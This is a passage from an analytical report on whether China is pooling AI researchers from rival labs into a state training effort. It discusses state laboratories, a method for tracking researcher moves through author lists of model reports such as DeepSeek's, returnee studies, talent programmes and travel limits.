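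The comparison with AI is weakest on the reason for pooling staff. In 1955 China had one small institute for nuclear physics and no bomb, and in 2019 it had no company that could make anything like ASML's best machine. Bringing people together disrupted little in both cases because China had no successful competitors in either field. Merging its AI labs would put at risk labs that are already successful.

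The best argument for a national training effort is the shortage of advanced chips. Five labs that each train a model use their chips on similar work, and one very large run on their combined chips might achieve more. But if that were the motive, the state would need the labs' computing power more than their people. It could give one lab access to the others' chips and leave nearly every engineer in place, which would produce hardly any of the traces in the table.

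## Tracing moves to state laboratories in public records

The Chinese state already has laboratories with large computers and experience training models, so it could bring engineers from several companies together without building a new site. Researchers can work at these laboratories without leaving their companies. No company would have to announce such a move, but it might show up in the author lists of technical papers.

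### Working for the state without changing employer

Chinese research organisations share staff in several ways besides secondment (借调), the temporary loan of an employee. A temporary posting (挂职) is similar but comes with a title, often deputy director, and normally lasts a year or two. Under a dual appointment (双聘), one person holds posts at two institutions.

Organisations can also work together without giving anyone a new post. In a joint laboratory, a company and an institute agree on common projects, and each side keeps paying its own staff. In joint doctoral supervision, a student enrols at a university but does much of the research at a laboratory, under a second supervisor. Such a student could spend years on a state project without appearing on any company's staff list.

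Senior Chinese scientists often hold several posts. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the example of Wang Jinqiao, who directs Wuhan AI Research, a state institute that planned a team of 200. Wang is also deputy chief engineer of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, a professor at the academy's university, and executive deputy director of a centre for large models.

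Company managers hold such posts too. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) reports that Wu Tian, a vice-president of the search company Baidu, was also deputy director of a national engineering laboratory for deep learning. Baidu led that laboratory.

A second post at a state institute is therefore weak evidence that a company researcher has joined a national project. A secondment from a leading lab would be stronger evidence, because somebody has to decide to send the engineer and the lab loses that engineer's time. But secondments are harder to detect, since the engineer's employer stays the same and organisations rarely announce them.

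Joint projects with state laboratories are also weak evidence of a national effort. In 2021 Baidu worked with Pengcheng Laboratory, a state institution in Shenzhen, on a language model with 260 billion parameters. Huawei and Peking University developed another large model, Pangu α, with the same laboratory, on a computer that Huawei had helped to build. Baidu and Huawei kept competing with each other. A joint model from Moonshot and Pengcheng would likewise not by itself show that a national effort had begun, though commentators might say it did.

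### Which laboratories could host a pooled team

Four institutions are the likeliest hosts, and reliable staff numbers are scarce for all of them.

| Institution | Origin | Staff | Ties to companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Shanghai city government, 2020 | No reliable figure | SenseTime helped to set it up; director formerly at JD.com |
| Pengcheng Laboratory, Shenzhen | Guangdong and Shenzhen governments, 2018 | No reliable figure | Joint models with Baidu and Huawei; 59 other partners, including universities and companies |
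| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Beijing, 2018, with state support | No reliable figure | Start-up founders speak at its conferences |
| Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) | Science ministry and Beijing city government, 2020 | 1,000 researchers planned; about 30 top scientists recruited | No known staff exchange with a leading lab |

Shanghai AI Laboratory is probably the best candidate, because it trains very large models itself. In February 2026 it released Intern-S1-Pro, a scientific model that uses about 22 billion of its trillion parameters on any one problem, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026). MERICS, a German institute that studies China, counts the lab among the state-backed laboratories leading China's AI research in its profile *Shanghai AI Lab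 driving both AI safety and development*.

Its leaders have also worked in the private sector. The director, Zhou Bowen, ran AI research at the online retailer JD.com, and the founding director, Tang Xiao'ou, co-founded the AI company SenseTime. Zhou is also a professor at Tsinghua University, according to *Zhou Bowen (周伯文)*, a page on the anonymous website Lab Index. Lab Index's profile of the laboratory, *PJLab*, estimates its budget at 5 billion to 8 billion yuan a year ($700 million to $1.1 billion) and reports that it has more than 30,000 AI chips. Nobody seems to have confirmed those figures. If the chip count is roughly right, the laboratory could train a large model without using a company's data centre.

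BIGAI looks like the more obvious home for a national project. Its sole mission is artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that equals or exceeds people at most mental tasks. Its director, Zhu Songchun, was formerly a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles. According to CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*, he compared the project in statements to state bodies with "two bombs, one satellite", China's nuclear, missile and space programme. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, calls AGI a top priority of the Communist Party's increasingly centralised technology planning.

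But CSET also found that BIGAI had chosen not to build very large language models. Zhu prefers systems that learn from little data. Zhu is also chief scientist of a sister institute in Wuhan, which is building a simulator of a whole society. Unless BIGAI has changed its approach, it has less use for DeepSeek's engineers than Shanghai AI Laboratory would.

BAAI has the closest social ties to the start-ups. A photograph in The Wire China's *Freezing China Out of Setting the Rules for AI* (2025) shows the chief executives of Moonshot, Zhipu, Baichuan and ModelBest in a discussion at BAAI's June 2024 conference. Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu, had a leading role at BAAI when it built its Wudao 2.0 language model. These ties would make recruiting easier, but they formed while the start-ups were becoming competitors. The United States has since put BAAI on a trade blacklist, which gives the academy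 ordinary reasons to be more secretive.

People also move from companies to state institutes through normal hiring. At an institute in Shanghai that applies AI to science, 40 per cent of the team have engineering experience from leading technology companies, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *SAIS builds AI-for-science ecosystem in Shanghai* (2026). If a former Alibaba engineer joined the institute, the first explanation to consider would be that they had simply changed jobs.

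### No reported transfers so far

There seem to be no reports, in English or Chinese, that anyone has sent researchers from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or another leading lab to one of these institutions.

The absence of reported moves to state laboratories is fairly good evidence against a large, open transfer. Journalists follow well-known Chinese AI researchers closely. KrASIA reported on the ten former employees in DeepSeek's V4 report in the month the model came out, and the Shanghai news site The Paper compiled a long list of departures from the company, which ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* summarises. All the destinations in these accounts are private companies. If thirty prominent researchers had gone to Shanghai AI Laboratory instead, somebody would probably have written about it.

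The lack of reports is much weaker evidence against a small or secret transfer. Journalists want to know which company has hired a star, but few would ask whether a little-known engineer now works in a different building. The authorities can also tell Chinese newspapers not to cover a subject.

### Following names between reports

Author lists offer a way to look for moves that journalists have missed. The method needs only public documents:

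1. Collect the author lists of a lab's successive model reports.
2. Match the names, allowing for initials and changed spellings.
3. Record each person's affiliations from recent papers, email addresses and institute websites.
4. Count the people who have left, the people who have vanished and the people with a new post at a state laboratory.
5. Repeat the count for an earlier pair of reports and compare the rates.

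DeepSeek is the easiest lab to study because its reports mark former employees with an asterisk. Alibaba's lists are less helpful. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Bai, Cai and colleagues, 2025) lists 64 core contributors to a model that handles images and text but does not mark anyone as having left.

The DeepSeek example uses the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and counts only people in research and engineering. *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists 211 such people, eight of them with an asterisk, so 203 were apparently still on the team in December 2025.

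In the V4 list of April 2026, seven of those 203 have an asterisk. Five more are missing without explanation, but one of these, "Z.Z. Ren", is almost certainly the "Zhizhou Ren" who appears for the first time. That leaves four unexplained absences, or three if the missing "H. Zhang" is Han Zhang or Haoling Zhang, both new names in V4.

The earlier comparison needs similar corrections. Between V3 and V3.2, two people moved from the research list to the business list, and two people listed by initials in V3 probably appear under their full names in V3.2.

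| | V3 to V3.2 | V3.2 to V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 2024 to December 2025 | December 2025 to April 2026 |
| Researchers on the team at the start | 140 | 203 |
| Newly marked as departed | 5 (3.6%) | 7 (3.4%) |
| Missing without a mark | 3 (2.1%) | 4 (2.0%) |
| Reported moves to state laboratories | None | None |

The percentages are almost the same, but the second period was much shorter, at about four and a half months. At the earlier pace, DeepSeek would have marked two or three departures in that time, but it marked seven. Departures may have sped up, though the numbers are too small to be sure. If the underlying rate had not changed, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in eleven.

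A faster rate of departures would not be evidence of state involvement. Wang Bingxuan, a core author of DeepSeek's first language model, went to Tencent, and Ruan Chong joined the self-driving company DeepRoute.ai, according to *DeepSeek Before V4*, another page on the anonymous site Lab Index. The new employers of some others seem to be unknown. Nothing suggests that they went to a state laboratory, but their later papers would be the most worth checking.

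The asterisks are a poor test for secondment because they mark people who have left the team, and someone on loan has not left. The four names that disappeared without an asterisk are more relevant. If the state had borrowed thirty DeepSeek researchers at the start of 2026 and DeepSeek had left them off the V4 list, about thirty names should have disappeared this way, but only four did.

That makes a transfer on this scale before April less likely but does not rule one out. DeepSeek might have kept crediting staff it had lent out, especially if they had worked on V4 before they left. The V4 list also came out a month before Bloomberg's first report on travel approval, so it cannot show what has happened since.

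Arrivals matter as much as departures, because DeepSeek could itself host a pooled team. V4 lists nearly 70 names under research that V3.2 did not. A few are earlier contributors whose names are now spelled differently, and most of the others are presumably new employees or interns, but any visitors from rival labs would also be among these names.

One check is to compare different companies' contributor lists. None of the 64 core contributors to Qwen3-VL appears among V4's 270 research names, so Alibaba had probably not sent members of that team to work openly on V4, though it could have sent someone else. Anyone could repeat this comparison whenever a leading lab publishes a report, and several matches between rivals would be worth investigating.

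### Why a count of state affiliations can mislead

The third step of the method is easy to get wrong. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) examined the careers of researchers who wrote DeepSeek's early papers. Of the 201 whose backgrounds they could establish, 171 had a current affiliation with a Chinese university or related research institution, according to a summary by the Hoover Institution.

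Many of these DeepSeek researchers were probably students or recent graduates whose database entries still gave their university. Because most Chinese universities are public, counting those affiliations as state employment would wrongly suggest that 85 per cent of the researchers already worked for the state. A new affiliation with a laboratory that could host a training project is better evidence, especially if several people from rival companies acquire the same one.

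In its 2026 update, the Hoover Institution could establish affiliations for only 271 of 356 DeepSeek authors. An analyst who finds no new state posts among those 271 still wouldn't know whether any of the other 85, who may be the youngest and least visible members of the team, had taken one.

### Errors in matching names

Many Chinese names written with different characters look identical in the Latin alphabet. The V4 list contains "Yao Li" twice, which could mean two people or a typing error, and the V3.2 list contains the name once. Ten of the research names in V4 have only initials before the surname. An analyst who searched for "W. Zhang" at a state laboratory would find many candidates and could easily pick the wrong one. Chinese characters, email addresses and lists of earlier co-authors help tell people apart.

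ByteDance's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that some of its authors appear under internal company aliases. These are workplace nicknames, unrelated to the false identity cards in the Shenzhen chip project. But if an engineer listed under a nickname moved to a state laboratory and published there under their real name, the two names would look like two different people, and the move would not be visible from author lists alone.

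The asterisks can mislead too. DeepSeek marked Yiyang Ma as departed in the V3 report, but the name appears without an asterisk in both later lists. Ma may have come back, perhaps after an internship, or two people may share the name.

Secrecy causes the most awkward error. A lab could leave engineers' names off its papers because they work on a classified project, which is what an analyst hopes to detect, but it could equally leave off its best engineers to hide them from headhunters. A careful organiser would keep adding the borrowed engineers' names to company papers, and the method would then find nothing.

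Author lists are also out of date when they appear. Lab Index reports that Ruan left DeepSeek in early 2025, but the V4 list still includes the name, with an asterisk, more than a year later. A new affiliation usually becomes public only with the person's first paper from the new institution, and someone doing secret work may never publish one.

### Conferences and publication counts

Conference attendance can help distinguish travel limits from a change of work. An analyst can list the papers that a lab's employees had accepted at a large international conference and check who presented them in person. If the lab still has many papers accepted but its staff have stopped attending, they are probably still doing similar research but having trouble travelling.

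A list of speakers doesn't show whether China stopped researchers from travelling or the host country refused them visas or issued them too late. Comparing conferences in the United States with those in countries that admit Chinese visitors more easily can help identify the cause. If attendance fell only at the American ones, visas or the Chinese advice against visiting America would be the likelier cause.

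Speaker lists from events inside China can also help show whether a researcher who stops appearing at foreign conferences has changed jobs. A researcher who still speaks at BAAI's meeting in Beijing probably has the same job. If they are also absent from that meeting and from their company's papers, the case deserves a closer look, although illness or a new employer could explain it.

Publication counts are easier to collect but harder to interpret because, as with the physics papers missing in 1942, researchers can stop publishing for several reasons. Company researchers also tend to publish in bursts when a model is ready, so six months without a paper is weak evidence of a move. Comparing a researcher with colleagues on the same team is more informative. Company policy is a good explanation if the whole team stops publishing, but a weaker one if only eight of its forty members do.

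Counts of joint papers need a baseline as well. Hannas and colleagues found that researchers at Xiamen University, a public institution, wrote 93 papers with Tencent, 46 with Huawei, 24 with Baidu and 11 with Alibaba between 2009 and mid-2021. One provincial university was working with four competitors at once, with no national project behind it. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* used papers from 2018 to 2022 to establish that China was seriously pursuing general AI. Publications are good evidence of a research goal like this because they show which subjects people study, but they are much worse evidence of who is secretly working together.

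### Georgetown's prototype warning system

The Georgetown team wanted to do this tracking continuously. In 2022 Hannas and colleagues described a prototype "watchboard" for Chinese AI research, modelled on the warning systems that intelligence agencies use for weapons. It was meant to show who in China was taking which steps towards broadly capable AI, not to detect staff being pooled.

The researchers began with a database of people and organisations. They profiled about 30 institutions, then added speakers at AGI conferences, scientists at institutes for brain-inspired AI, and authors in Chinese academic journals. They used email addresses to confirm where the brain-inspired AI scientists worked. They also periodically searched the database, news feeds, the wider internet and a large collection of scholarly papers for a list of Chinese and English keywords. Software removed duplicates and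 produced alerts, and people who could read Chinese decided which alerts mattered.

A separate list set out events that analysts should watch for. Three of them concern staff:

- movements or concentrations of known researchers
- the "disappearance" of significant researchers or lines of research
- the arrival of specialists from abroad, whether foreigners or returning Chinese

Other indicators include secret AI programmes, new buildings, concentrations of computing power and suspicious purchases by the police or security ministries. The staff indicators fit the question of a national training effort well, but the list gives no baselines for them and does not specify how many researchers have to disappear before anyone should worry. DeepSeek's reports provide a rough baseline for one lab. Three or four names went missing without a mark in each comparison, so another four would not justify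 alarm.

The team published one success and one failure. At Xiamen University, where an earlier AGI programme had ended in 2011, their searches found a new AI institute, ties to large companies and a recovery in AGI papers. They concluded that the university was probably returning to AGI research, although they found no active AGI programme there.

The team recognised Wuhan's importance only after the Institute of Automation announced a general AI project there in July 2021, even though earlier evidence was public. One school at Wuhan University had published more AI papers in Chinese journals in 2015 than any other institution in the team's data, and it ranked second in 2020. Two scientists in the city had received grants of $10.2 million and $2.8 million, when similar grants averaged about $115,000. The team noticed those grants but set them aside as outliers. They also overlooked the opening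 of a large AI computing centre in May 2021.

This failure is a warning for anyone tracking AI staff. The leading labs are mostly in Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai, so an analyst would naturally watch those cities. But a pooled team might work somewhere else, and the first sign of it could be a number that looks like a mistake.

Hannas and colleagues proposed an office of eleven people to run the system, six of them Chinese linguists. No government seems to have adopted the idea on the scale they wanted. In 2025 Hannas and colleagues wrote that the United States and its allies still lacked a reliable way to track China's AI progress. They had an interest in that conclusion because they had proposed the remedy, but nobody appears to have built a public system that would prove them wrong.

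Watching for a pooled training team would take fewer people. One analyst who reads Chinese could compare the author lists on new papers from ten labs and look for missing researchers in the papers and on the websites of the main state laboratories. A cluster of moves should trigger an alert, for example if five people from at least two rival labs list the same new state affiliation within six months. One such move could easily be an ordinary job change, but five would be hard to explain unless the laboratory had just begun a public hiring drive.

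## Reading the recruitment of researchers from abroad

A national project could also hire people from abroad, as the chipmaking project in Shenzhen did with engineers from ASML. Chinese AI researchers have been returning from American companies and universities for years. Some joined companies that recruited and paid them without government help, and others came through state talent programmes. We can learn about a national project from a famous researcher's return only if we know who recruited them and where they now work.

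### How many come back

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, gives the clearest count of returns. It uses a sample from an earlier study, which picked 175 of the 1,428 papers accepted in 2019 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and traced all 675 authors. Of those authors, 100 had a first degree from a Chinese university and were studying or working at an American institution. When Sheehan and Zhuang looked up the same 100 people in 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had left for Chinese companies or universities, and 3 had gone to other countries.

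With a sample this small, the true share who returned over those six years could be anywhere from about 5 to 17 per cent. It might also be a little higher than the count suggests, because the study classified institutions by where they are headquartered, so someone who moved from Seattle to Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing could count as having stayed.

Where the researchers went is more useful than the total. Two of the ten founded start-ups, two took leading roles at large technology companies and five became professors at top Chinese universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, started Moonshot in 2023. These are ordinary careers spread over many employers, although the study would not show whether a professor also had a second job in secret.

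The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* uses a larger and newer sample, tracing almost 4,000 researchers who wrote 600 randomly chosen papers from NeurIPS 2025. Among the Chinese researchers with graduate degrees from abroad, 28 per cent were back in China, up from 12 per cent in 2019. Sheehan and Zhuang followed the same 100 people over time, and 40 of them now hold professorships in America. The Economist compared two different groups, and the 2025 group presumably includes young researchers who went home straight after their doctorates. Both results can be right if established researchers mostly stay in America while new graduates increasingly leave.

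Returnees are still a small part of China's workforce. According to The Economist, half of the 2025 authors had begun their careers in China, and 68 per cent of authors with a Chinese first degree had remained in the country. If the other 32 per cent all took graduate degrees abroad and 28 per cent of them came back, returnees would make up about 4.5 per cent of all authors. Since about 37 per cent of all authors work for Chinese organisations, roughly one in eight authors at those organisations would be a returnee. This rough estimate suggests that a national project could find most of its staff without recruiting anyone from abroad.

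The most recent study, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, covers the same conference with a different method. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that they used career histories that researchers had entered on OpenReview, the website NeurIPS uses to receive papers. They found full histories for more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors. Of these, 41 per cent worked in China and 34 per cent in the United States, compared with 27 per cent and 46 per cent in 2022.

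That is a large change in three years, but it does not measure how many people moved home. Ma and Yang found that more Chinese researchers were staying in China to work, and they pointed to job openings there and tighter American visa rules. The share of AI researchers in America with a Chinese first degree even rose by four percentage points. Fortune (2026) reports a Stanford finding that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017. That fall will eventually reduce the number of people who could return from America.

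Conference data also miss some of the most important researchers. The Economist warned that Chinese researchers may have stronger incentives to present at NeurIPS, while many of America's best researchers work in labs that publish little. Anyone who returned to China for a secret project would probably stop submitting papers and so drop out of these samples.

The delay before researchers return also complicates the picture. China AI Atlas, a website that analyses the OpenReview profiles of 10,969 researchers, estimates that they tend to return after seven to ten years. The number of new PhDs in its data each year grew from 164 in 2015 to 1,480 in 2025. Many of them trained in China, but if the number who trained abroad also grew, returns should rise into the 2030s even without a new government campaign. A doubling of returnees between 2025 and 2029 might then reflect larger graduating classes.

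### What the DeepSeek careers show

The Hoover Institution's 2025 study seems closer to the question because it is about one leading lab. Zegart and Johnston looked up the 223 people who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, and reconstructed their careers from the institutions recorded on their papers. Of the 201 people with usable records, 49 had an American affiliation at some point. For 31 of those 49, it lasted one year. Nine had spent five years or more in the United States, and only three of those nine still had an American affiliation.

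The June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution found 80 people with an American affiliation in the larger group of 356. Among contributors who had moved between countries, 70.3 per cent ended up in China. How long a person stayed in America did not predict whether they returned.

These figures probably exaggerate how many DeepSeek researchers have worked in America. OpenAlex can confuse people whose names look alike in the Latin alphabet. The 2025 list of American institutions includes the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen, a children's hospital in Boston and a cancer centre in Houston. Mistaken identity is the more likely explanation for most of these, though a few language-model engineers might have worked in medicine. The study also describes Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, as moving repeatedly between China and the United States, although he studied and built his companies in Hangzhou.

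The Economist found that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model had a degree from outside China. Hoover's records list foreign affiliations for several of the same people. Short research visits could explain some of the difference, since visiting students do not receive degrees, but could hardly explain all of it.

The Hoover study is good evidence that DeepSeek relies mainly on people trained in China, but even a perfect version of it would not show who brought the researchers who had been abroad home. A student who spends a year at an American university and returns to finish a Chinese degree has not been recruited by anyone. The study also can't show whether researchers joined DeepSeek because it advertised good jobs or because a ministry assigned them there.

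### Companies hiring for themselves

For the best-known recent moves, the employer is public. CNBC's *China may move toward U.S. path on AI as firms poach employees* (2026) reports three:

- Wu Yonghui, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, left in February 2025 to head research at ByteDance's Seed team.
- Yao Shunyu, a researcher at OpenAI, joined Tencent in the year before June 2026 and is now its chief AI scientist.
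- Hao Zhou, a researcher at Google DeepMind, reportedly joined Alibaba by June 2026 to work on Qwen. Neither Zhou nor Alibaba immediately answered CNBC's questions.

These hires conflict with Alexander Yen's claim, in a piece for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, that no high-profile moves from Western to Chinese AI companies had been publicly reported. Wu had moved more than a year before Yen made that claim.

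Three senior people from American labs went to three Chinese competitors, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba. If one authority were placing returnees in a single team, it would have little reason to let them spread out this way. Three hires are a small sample, and a small secret team could exist alongside them. But they are evidence about the people a national project would want most, because Wu and Yao had seen how American frontier labs work and came back to lead research.

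Yao's ambitions do not amount to a national plan. At a Tencent event in Beijing, he said that "in China we should establish a long-term AGI organization". Tencent had organised the event with local authorities, and a senior Beijing official gave the opening remarks. But Yao shared the stage with an executive from Tencent's cloud business and also talked about apps, costs and smaller models. Chinese officials often open company events, so the official's presence is no evidence that the government had assigned Yao to the job.

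Some people return for reasons unrelated to companies or the state. 凤凰网, summarising a Bloomberg article, quotes a researcher who studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and joined Z.ai after living apart from his wife: "I came back for my wife." Yang Zhilin turned down a chance to work for Apple, which was willing to employ him in its Beijing office. By summer 2026 investors valued his company at $35 billion.

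### What the government offers

Zwetsloot writes in *China's Approach to Tech Talent* that Chinese officials see America's ability to keep Chinese talent as a serious obstacle to their technological ambitions. They have long paid people to come back. The best-known programme, the Thousand Talents Plan, began in 2008 and by 2018 had brought in more than 7,000 experts, mostly overseas Chinese. *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025) counts about 100 top AI researchers among them, an average of ten a year.

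Under that plan, a university, institute or company usually found the candidate and applied with them, and central officials decided which applications to fund. The state therefore did not normally choose where a recruit worked. China stopped publicising the plan around 2018, when American investigators began to look closely at scientists who took part. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist convicted in an American court of crimes connected with hiding his links to the plan, now works in Shenzhen. This history gives later programmes an ordinary reason to keep their recruits' names secret.

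| Offer | Terms | Published numbers | Who chooses the workplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousand Talents Plan, from 2008 | Pay and research money | Over 7,000 recruits by 2018, about 100 of them top AI researchers | The recruit and a host employer, with central approval of the funding |
| Young Thousand Talents | Research funding and larger teams | No current figure for AI | Usually the recruit and a host university or institute |
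| Qiming Plan | Salary above 700,000 yuan ($100,000), research grants, help with housing | No figure for AI | Unclear |
| Shenzhen | Up to 1 million yuan (about $150,000) for eligible founders | No total | The founder, who presumably has to set up in the city |
| Yizhuang district, Beijing | Housing, offices and promises of capital | No total | The founder, who presumably has to set up in the district |
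| K visa for young foreign scientists and engineers, from October 2025 | Entry without an invitation from a Chinese employer | No figure for AI | The visa holder |

Qiming is the most relevant of these programmes because it is national and current, and little is known about where its recruits go. Its salary is generous for a young professor but would not draw many senior people away from an American AI company. A programme meant for a frontier training project would need to pay far more, or add signing bonuses like those for chip engineers, which started at 3 million yuan.

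The city offers tend to disperse researchers rather than pool them. Shenzhen and Beijing each want returnees to start companies locally, so each new grant tends to create another small competitor. The offers also cover many kinds of business. A state trying to gather its AI researchers in one team could still tolerate this competition between cities, but it would gain little from it.

The K visa is for foreigners, although it is sometimes grouped with these offers. A Chinese citizen returning from California does not need a visa. The K visa could help a Chinese-born researcher who has taken American citizenship, or an Indian engineer who has never worked in China. Because applicants do not need a Chinese employer, officials cannot use the visa to influence which lab a person joins, although they still decide who receives one.

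The visa does not seem to have brought in many AI researchers so far. *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a New York Times article published in the Straits Times, reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person had gone the other way. The visa existed for only the last three months of that year, so the figure is a poor test of its effect, but it shows how low the starting point was.

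Officials can also approach people directly. An opinion article in The Straits Times claims that the Chinese government has been willing to ask experts abroad to return in other technology fields. A phone call from an official would not appear in any programme's statistics. If the official also named the job, the call would be a stronger sign of a national effort than a grant.

### Which recruitment would suggest a pooled team

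Hiring returnees at a publicly funded research institute is not enough to show a national training effort. Zhu Songchun came back from California in 2020 to lead the state's Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Wang Zhongyuan, who runs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, previously worked for Microsoft and Facebook, according to The Washington Times (2025). Both institutes recruit openly, and companies have kept building competing models.

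Senior returnees also often choose an institution they already know. CSET's *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* describes how the physicist Gao Huajian left Brown University and a Singaporean institute for Tsinghua University in January 2024, after some 40 years abroad. Gao and other senior scientists in the study had long worked with Chinese institutions before they moved, and some had held posts there. If a returnee joins a state laboratory after ten years of visits and joint papers, those ties are a better explanation than a sudden order from Beijing.

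State-funded offers that bring people with complementary skills into one team would suggest a national training effort, especially if the team has no public name. Training a frontier model takes different specialists to prepare the data, design the network, keep thousands of chips working together, and improve the finished model through trial and error. A university department would rarely hire all of them in the same year, because it seldom trains models that large. A company would, but it would normally pay them itself and advertise the jobs.

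If four such specialists returned within a year on Qiming funding, had contracts that named no employer, and all moved to the same district of Shanghai, that would be worth investigating even if nobody had mentioned a national project. The evidence for such a project would be stronger if engineers from DeepSeek or Alibaba were working with them, because a new state lab staffed only by returnees would add a competitor without pooling the existing labs.

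By contrast, a long list of eminent returnees from unrelated fields is very weak evidence of a national training effort. South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) includes a Nobel laureate and the creator of the first app for identifying plants. Such a list may reveal something about American science funding or Chinese universities, but these people would have little role in a team that trains language models.

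Company hiring is not entirely reassuring, because the employer's name would not reveal whether a researcher had been lent to a state team. Huawei hires its own staff and also coordinates the government's chipmaking project, so Tencent could in principle hire an American-trained scientist and then lend that person to the state. But Yao speaks in public about Tencent's products, including on stage with its cloud division, and so spends at least some time on the company's business. Hires whom companies never mention again would be harder to interpret.

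### Travel limits make returning less attractive

A researcher in California who is considering a job in Beijing now has to wonder whether they will need permission to leave China. They may have a house or children at school in America, or a conference to attend every summer. If the job is important enough, they have also had reason since September 2026 to worry about their spouse's travel.

The travel limits make China's offer worse, especially for Chinese citizens abroad, the researchers it has the best chance of recruiting. They are far more likely to come than foreigners are, and the broad national security ground for an exit ban applies to them. Foreigners are harder to stop at the border and can be reasonably confident of going home, but few of them come.

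Requiring approval to travel could also discourage people who want to live in two places. Guo Yichen, a founder with degrees from Berkeley and Harvard, runs an AI company from Singapore and spends half his time in Beijing, according to 凤凰网. Nothing suggests that Guo needs approval to travel. But someone with a similar life who became important enough to be put on the list might have to choose one city, and might choose Singapore.

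Nusca reported that Damien Ma, whose study found more top researchers in China than in America, thinks incentives keep talent better than coercion. His figures give this view some support. China's share rose from 27 to 41 per cent by 2025, before Bloomberg reported that lab staff needed approval to travel, so China was gaining researchers while most of them could still leave. He and Yang attributed the rise to jobs in China and obstacles in America.

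Companies would bear much of the cost of travel limits. If a limit makes a job less pleasant, the employer may have to pay more to fill it. Semafor's *China's AI talent war heats up* reports that ByteDance was offering its AI staff special stock options to stop them leaving, and that a Chinese robotics start-up had advertised an $18 million salary for a chief scientist.

The strongest argument for the contrary view is that few researchers return. Only ten of the 100 researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed went to China in six years, and for most of that time nobody had reported travel limits on AI staff. Even if the limits deterred half of a similar group of ten, China would lose five people. It has many researchers trained at home, and losing one experienced team could do more harm than losing those five returnees. Manus moved its headquarters and core technical staff to Singapore within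 months of its launch. A ban on such departures works immediately, whereas higher pay works only if foreign companies don't raise theirs too.

Supporters of this view could add that alternatives abroad are getting worse. The American government has proposed a fee of $103,265 on new H-1B visas, the usual work visa for foreign engineers. A Chinese researcher who can't easily stay in America might accept travel limits at home. Yen, who opposes such controls, concedes that they may help China keep key staff.

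This argument is strong on numbers, but it wrongly treats returnees as interchangeable. One of those ten people, Yang, founded Moonshot. If fear of losing the right to travel had kept him in America in 2023, China might have one fewer leading lab, and a list of the departures that travel limits prevented would not show that loss. The most successful researchers also have the most reason to expect officials to require approval for their travel, while an ordinary graduate can assume that officials would not notice a trip abroad.

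Restrictions can also limit what researchers learn from each other. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told Times Higher Education, in *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US*, that returning scholars take with them tacit knowledge, the practical judgement that papers leave out. In CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), a Singapore-based analyst named Li expected famous researchers and founders to keep crossing borders while students and mid-career engineers moved less, and warned that "what stops moving is the tacit layer". Li was discussing restrictions on both sides, including American visa rules. China's approval lists might reverse this pattern, since they apply to prominent people first.

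Over the next year or two, the limits probably keep more experienced people in China than they deter from returning, because the pool of experienced people who might return is so small. Over ten years, Ma's view looks stronger. No available study can settle this, since even Hoover's update covers papers only up to April 2026, a month before the approval requirement became public. Repeating Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up with people who were in America in early 2026 would show whether the senior ones return less often than before.

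The conflict between the two policies is also weak evidence about a national project. A government building one might well attract experts and then stop them leaving, as the chip project's organisers seem to have done. But the same conflict would arise without any common plan if security officials wanted fewer leaks and science officials wanted more researchers. The contracts offered to returnees would be better evidence. If state offers began to require recruits to hand over their passports and accept whatever workplace an agency assigned, recruitment and travel control would have become parts of one scheme.

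## Checking whether rival labs still compete for staff

An engineer who needs permission to leave China can still resign from Alibaba and join Tencent. Routine tightening of travel rules should therefore leave domestic competition for staff largely intact, whereas a pooled national effort would have to take experienced people away from competing projects.

A headhunter quoted in 智能涌现's article on the hiring market, *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, estimates that about 200 people in China can lead a large pretraining run, the costly first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Another headhunter, who gave the name Allen, told 凤凰网 that only about ten Chinese companies can invest steadily in pretraining. If the 200 were spread evenly across those companies, each would have about 20, and a national team of 60 would take about six from each. Rivals trying to hire the same people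 would probably notice the losses.

| Sign | If the state were pooling staff | If it were only tightening controls |
|---|---|---|
| Moves between labs | Fewer, or mostly towards one organisation | Continue in several directions |
| Pay offers | Could rise, because fewer experts are left to hire | Depend on how much money companies have |
| Start-ups founded by senior staff | Rare | Continue |
| New companies training models | Officials discourage them | Continue to appear |
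| Fundraising | A state body takes over the payroll | Each lab raises money and pays its own staff |
| Model releases | Some labs slow down or stop, after a delay | Each lab keeps releasing models |

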